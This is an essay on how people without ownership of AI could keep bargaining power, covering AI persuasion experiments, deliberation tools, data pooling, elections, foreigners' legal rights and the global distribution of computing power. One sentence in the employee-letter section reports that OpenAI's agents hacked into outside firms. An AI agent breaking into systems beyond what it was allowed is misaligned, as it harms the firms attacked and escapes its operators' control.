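A ruler might prefer to convince people that they have nothing to protest about. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for around 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

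| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated with how much of the partner's writing was false.

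AI could also persuade people to give money. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

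Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour rich organisations, which can use more of it, or the companies that build it, which can decide what their models will argue for. It could also help small charities and activists compete. The builders seem to have the bigger advantage, because paying for computing is easier than finding an audience. An AI's side of a typical conversation comes to about 1,800 words. If that costs ten cents, an association with $2 million could pay for 20 million conversations, but it would find it much harder to get 20 million people to chat with the AI for 14 minutes. A company whose chatbot people use every week already has that audience.

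Regular contact is more valuable because persuasive effects fade. If an association persuades 5% of voters to have one conversation months before an election, and the remaining effect is 1.9 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by about 0.1 points. If half of all voters use a chatbot that makes the same case in the final week, with an effect of 12.9 points, average opinion moves by about 6.5 points. These are points on an attitude scale, not votes, and users would probably notice if a chatbot argued a case to them for 14 minutes. Still, controlling the chatbot seems to matter more than owning the most chips.

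### Reading the files and agreeing what to do

AI can also help citizens, most obviously in discovering abuses. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, contained about 11.5 million documents. At a minute per document, one full-time reader would need about 96 years, so hundreds of journalists shared the work. A local newsroom with good AI could search a leak of that size, or every contract its city has signed, although a reporter would still have to check each finding against the original document.

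These tools inform people only if somebody supplies the documents. If software replaces a ministry's staff, there may be nobody left inside who objects strongly enough to leak them. Journalists would then depend more on laws that make governments publish their records.

Other tools help people agree. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups of people in Britain write down their views on disputed political questions. An AI drafted statements that the whole group might support, the members criticised them, and the AI revised them. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

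That is only a slight preference, but software could mediate for ten thousand groups at once, and its owner could steer all of them. If the software cut every mention of a boycott from its drafts, the members of any one group might think nobody else had suggested one.

Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing to act, but a conditional pledge could help people coordinate. For example, a bank's customers could each promise to move their accounts if 100,000 others made the same promise, and software would keep their names secret until enough people had signed. The pledge would put pressure on the bank only if those customers had enough money in it.

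Movements already make decisions online. In 2025 young activists in Nepal used Discord, a chat service, to choose an interim government after protests brought down the old one. Chenoweth and Cebul warn that movements without leaders find it hard to bargain, because nobody can make promises on everyone's behalf.

### Something to withhold

People whose work nobody needs may still produce information that AI companies want. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool the rights to what they produce and let trusted organisations negotiate for them. The terms could cover payment, reports on how a company uses the data, and limits on what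 it builds with the data. For example, a payroll clerks' association might license records of how its members resolve difficult cases, on condition that nobody uses the records for surveillance.

Unlike research tools and deliberation software, this would give people something to withhold. Competition law is an obstacle because regulators might treat the pool as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify which joint ventures are legal.

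The pool would also need a large majority of papers to join. Suppose an AI company needs fresh reporting from any 300 of 1,000 local newspapers. If 600 papers refuse to sell except through the pool, the company can buy from the other 400. The pool can hold out for better terms only when it has more than 700 members, and the closer it gets to that number, the more an outsider can charge for selling separately.

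AI companies also already hold huge amounts of text, and a boycott can't remove what their models have learned from it. People can withhold only new material, such as this week's news or a clerk's corrections to software being trained to do her job. Those corrections will be most valuable to her employer shortly before it stops needing her, so clerks would have to reach a deal early.

Employees of AI companies have more to withhold than most people. On 28 July 2026, some of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They want to be able to slow down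 if necessary but did not call for a pause now (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Some employees were still nervous. An early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also said the world may have to pace AI development, after OpenAI's agents hacked into outside firms. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate.

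The statement informs the public and unites employees of rival companies, but it doesn't threaten to withhold anything. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That letter bears more directly on non-owners, because the dispute was partly about mass surveillance of Americans. If the same people threatened to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, they could put real pressure on their employers, but only while the companies still need them.

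A slower pace would also give everyone else more time to bargain. If AI took fifteen years rather than five to replace most office workers, they would have ten more years in which a strike could win them shares, legal protections or a guaranteed income.

### What can votes do when strikes can't?

A vote counts the same whether or not anyone needs the voter's work. With a majority, non-owners could tax capital, restrict what AI the government buys and replace officials who mistreat them. An election also solves much of the coordination problem. Everyone votes at around the same time, so nobody has to take the risk of going first. The ballot is secret, so a government with perfect facial recognition could see who voted but not how. Afterwards, opponents of the government can learn from the published result how many of them there are.

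Elections can also make a movement's gains last. Chenoweth and Cebul describe electoral politics as the link between disruptive protest and lasting reform, at least in democracies. Their example is Zohran Mamdani, whom young voters helped elect mayor of New York in 2025.

Votes are much less useful between elections. A union can strike the week after an employer breaks a promise, but voters may have to wait years, and a president could do a lot of harm in that time. Referendums that citizens can call by collecting signatures would shorten the wait. Many American states have them, but there are none at the national level.

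Votes protect people only if the count is honest, and a small group can check it. To reverse a two-point lead, someone has to switch at least one vote in every hundred. If that happens, officials who draw 300 paper ballots at random and compare each with its electronic record have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered record. A large state needs to check hardly any more ballots than a small one. But the officials need paper records that nobody has tampered with, and observers from rival parties have to watch them draw the sample.

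An accurate vote count doesn't protect citizens if the people in power decide who may vote, as they did in the Jim Crow South, or if AI can work out from people's messages how they voted. With that information, a government could punish people for how they voted without opening a ballot. Fixed formulas for government payments and independent courts would make such punishment harder. Voters also need to know whether their chatbots favour one side. Outsiders could check by asking each chatbot thousands of matched questions about rival candidates and publishing the answers, provided the law stopped companies from blocking the tests.

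Even after an honest count, the loser still has to leave office. In Serbia, such a count exposed the fraud, but the miners and the police also helped make Milošević give way. A country with automated mines and police would need another way to put pressure on a defeated president. The law could, for example, make a president's authority over automated forces expire at the end of the term, and have the legislature and the courts jointly transfer it to the certified winner. The machines would then stop following the orders of a president who refused to go, unless he had already had the software changed.

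## What protects people outside the countries that control advanced AI?

A law that gives control of automated forces to the certified winner of an American election protects Americans. A payroll clerk in Kenya has no vote in that election, even if American software takes over her job. She pays no income tax to Washington, and a strike by every clerk in Nairobi would not stop a data centre in Texas. American soldiers and officials have few relatives in Kenya, so they may be less likely to refuse an order that harms people there. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate, and AI executives become powerful enough to dictate terms to those countries.

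Rich democracies also seem to show less goodwill to foreigners than to their own citizens. They spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, healthcare and other social programmes at home. In 2024 the main donor countries spent about a third of 1% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID.

The Kenyan clerk's best protection is her own government, which still needs her taxes and her vote. How well it could support her depends partly on what foreign AI companies charge. Suppose 50,000 clerks in a country like hers earn $6,000 each, or $300 million in total, and pay 20% of that, or $60 million, in tax. If several AI companies compete to replace them and the software costs $30 million, local employers save $270 million. A 30% tax on that saving raises $81 million, which is $21 million more than the clerks paid, so the government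 could support them. If one company dominates and charges $270 million, employers save only $30 million and the tax raises $9 million. The US government could tax the dominant company's profits and share the revenue with American clerks, but Kenya would struggle to tax those profits.

### Constitutional rights abroad

In 1986 American drug agents searched two homes in Mexico belonging to René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican they suspected of leading a smuggling gang. They had permission from the Mexican police but no American warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, does not cover a non-resident foreigner's property abroad. The majority read the amendment's phrase "the people" as meaning members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to it. Any limits on such searches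 would have to come from diplomacy, treaties or legislation, and so from politicians whom foreigners can't vote out. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the American government required foreigners to obey its laws in their own countries but could investigate them there without obeying the Fourth Amendment.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, gave no weight to the words "the people". He relied more on practical obstacles, such as the lack of local judges who could issue a warrant and the need to cooperate with foreign officials. These obstacles would matter much less if an American agency used AI to search a Kenyan's emails on a server in Virginia. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Fourth Amendment applies to such a search.

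Congress has mostly done little to protect foreigners from US surveillance. From 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Michigan Public (2026) reports that agencies used it on hundreds of thousands of people a year. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders could run for up to a year, after which agencies would generally need a separate order for each target. That would help foreigners, though that was mostly not the aim. One proposal before Congress was to require a warrant for searching the collected messages for information about Americans, while still letting agencies collect foreigners' messages without one.

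The U.S. Supreme Court gave foreigners more protection in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). The United States was holding foreign prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, a naval base it leases from Cuba, and Congress had barred them from asking a federal judge to review their detention. The government argued that the prisoners had no constitutional right to ask because Cuba was still formally sovereign there. The Court ruled for the prisoners by five votes to four, relying on the actual control the United States had held over the base for more than a century. It held that Congress and the president cannot "switch the Constitution on or off at will" by choosing where to hold people.

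The judgment lists three factors that decide when this right reaches prisoners abroad: the prisoner's citizenship and status, including how fairly officials determined that status; where the prisoner was captured and held; and the practical obstacles to a hearing. Colangelo (2012) points out in *De facto Sovereignty* that this leaves it unclear when the right extends beyond Guantanamo. A person whose own government detains her on the advice of American software would have a weak case, since the United States doesn't control the prison. *Boumediene* also concerned only detention, so it wouldn't help someone who has lost her income.

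Later case law is discouraging. The United States required organisations that received its HIV and AIDS funding to adopt a policy against prostitution. In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this condition for American organisations because it violated their freedom of speech. In 2020 the Court let the government impose it on those organisations' foreign affiliates, because foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

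Foreigners who live in the United States are better protected than people abroad but less protected than citizens. They have rights to free speech, fair trials and equal protection of the law. They also work and pay taxes, so the state has much the same material reason to look after them as it has for citizens. But they can't vote in federal elections, and Congress can treat them in ways it can't treat citizens, including deporting them. The government's $1,000 payment to newborns, for example, goes only to citizens. A country that no longer needs foreign workers would have less reason to let them stay.

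### Where is the computing power?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power that chip makers have supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The other 18% or so went to countries with nearly four-fifths of the world's people. The United States has roughly 75 times as much per person as those countries.

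Many rich allies have very little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at under 5% in 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI sites in operation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suitable for AI in only 32 countries.

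Counting data centres by location also overstates how much other countries control. According to the ITU, American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The companies that train the most capable models are even more concentrated. Goldstein and Salib count only American companies as frontier developers, and the main challengers are Chinese. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

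China is a partial exception to American control, since it has strong developers and makes some of its own chips. But according to Epoch AI, its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

### What can other countries withhold?

Countries that supply the AI industry have the most obvious leverage. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC as the maker of about 90% of those chips. Cutting off supplies would not stop chips that are already running. But if a country's computing power normally triples every year, losing one year's supply would leave it with a third of what it would have had, and losing two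 years' would leave it with a ninth.

The United States could respond to an embargo by building its own factories, or by withholding the American parts that ASML's machines need. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter China, so it is unlikely to threaten an embargo. China has been more willing to use its control of supplies. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chip-making equipment. Within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce, in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A country that controls supplies can therefore force a concession, at least if it is strong enough to withstand retaliation.

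Embargoes also don't block all access to chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would account for about a third of China's computing power. Chinese customers can also generally rent chips legally in other countries.

A country without important supplies can still set conditions for access to its customers, as the EU does with its AI Act. The US government can respond with trade threats. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. An AI company could also threaten to leave. If a country provides 2% of the company's revenue but its banks and hospitals all run on the company's models, leaving would cost the company little and might bring the country to a halt. Carvalho thinks the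 largest AI companies could carry out the equivalent of strikes against nations by denying them critical applications. Countries therefore have the most leverage before their hospitals depend on one supplier, and buying from two would preserve some of it.

A state can tax, inspect or seize data centres on its territory. But seized chips soon become outdated, and the owner could move the work elsewhere and refuse to send replacements. The US government can also decide who gets chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the caps that May, but a later president could bring them back.

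Foreigners can also buy shares in AI companies, for example through national wealth funds. This brings in income but rarely much control, because founders often keep most of the votes. The controlling state can also tax the income. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose own taxes the US government considered unfair. The threat led the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, to agree to spare American companies from parts of a global minimum tax, and Congress then removed the provision.

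Open-weight models are the hardest protection to take away once people have downloaded them, but they are expensive to run, even for governments. At $3 an hour per chip, $100 million a year would rent about 3,800 H100s, or roughly 0.2% of OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025. That is enough to run a tax office or a health service, but not to compete with a frontier developer. An open-weight developer's home state could also forbid it to publish newer models. If AI systems double in capability every four months, a two-year-old copy is six doublings behind the newest systems.

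Countries that bargain together have more to withhold, but an outsider can try to split them by offering one a better deal. The United States has built its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure supplies for AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, which supports the coalition, warns that treating partners as "vassals rather than stakeholders" will cause a backlash.

For now, the US government wants foreign customers for American AI. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* describes an American programme that would give selected AI providers faster export licences, financing and help with sales abroad. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* assumes that the American lead gives the country only a narrow and probably shrinking chance to shape how AI spreads. If so, other countries can wait for better terms. If the lead is growing, they should bargain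 now, because they will lose bargaining power, like workers whose jobs AI will soon take.

### Should democracies spread computing power among themselves?

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) lists building more data centres in allied democracies as one of its twelve funding priorities. It argues that dangerous concentration is less likely if several allied democracies hold the computing power behind advanced AI than if one country holds it all, provided the group stays well ahead of authoritarian rivals. A president who took control of American AI would then face other governments with powerful AI of their own.

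Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that allies could attract data centres without large subsidies. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a typical American data centre $543 million, over 5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. They conclude that countries should concentrate on faster permits and grid connections, but acknowledge that the estimates depend on many contestable assumptions. Speed is also not an advantage particular to democracies. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, is the fastest of the ten countries in the model, taking about 22 months from approval to running chips, though war in the region could slow it down.

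One objection is that the plan would speed up a dangerous race. A group of countries that aims to stay well ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and 80,000 Hours warns that conflict between great powers could push armies into deploying AI before it is safe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to shift the balance towards democracies, not speed up building overall.

Whether that is possible depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, a new data centre in Finland will mostly use chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas, and the world's total computing power will hardly change. If permits and electricity are scarce, faster approval in Finland will put chips to work that would have sat idle, and the total will rise. The paper's emphasis on delays suggests that permits and electricity do limit the industry, so its plan would probably speed up AI somewhat.

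A second objection is that hardware abroad still depends on its supplier. If American companies own the data centres in ten allied countries, one order from Washington could affect all ten. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court nonetheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

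This objection seems stronger than the first, but governments can partly address it. A host country could require local ownership of the chips and keep a copy of the model that it may run if the supplier cuts it off. It could also require a year's notice before any service ends. The supplier would then no longer be able to stop the country's hospitals overnight, though it could still withhold newer chips and models.

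Even then, the leverage would belong to governments. A French data centre might help the French president resist Washington, but a clerk in Lyon would still need courts and elections to protect her from the French president. The Kenyan clerk would benefit only if the coalition admitted her country or sold it computing power on fair terms. The almost six billion people without free and fair elections have the least protection, because they can't remove their own rulers and the coalition is meant to keep its lead over many of those rulers. Sending more chips to these countries would probably not help, since the rulers could use the chips to watch their people more closely.
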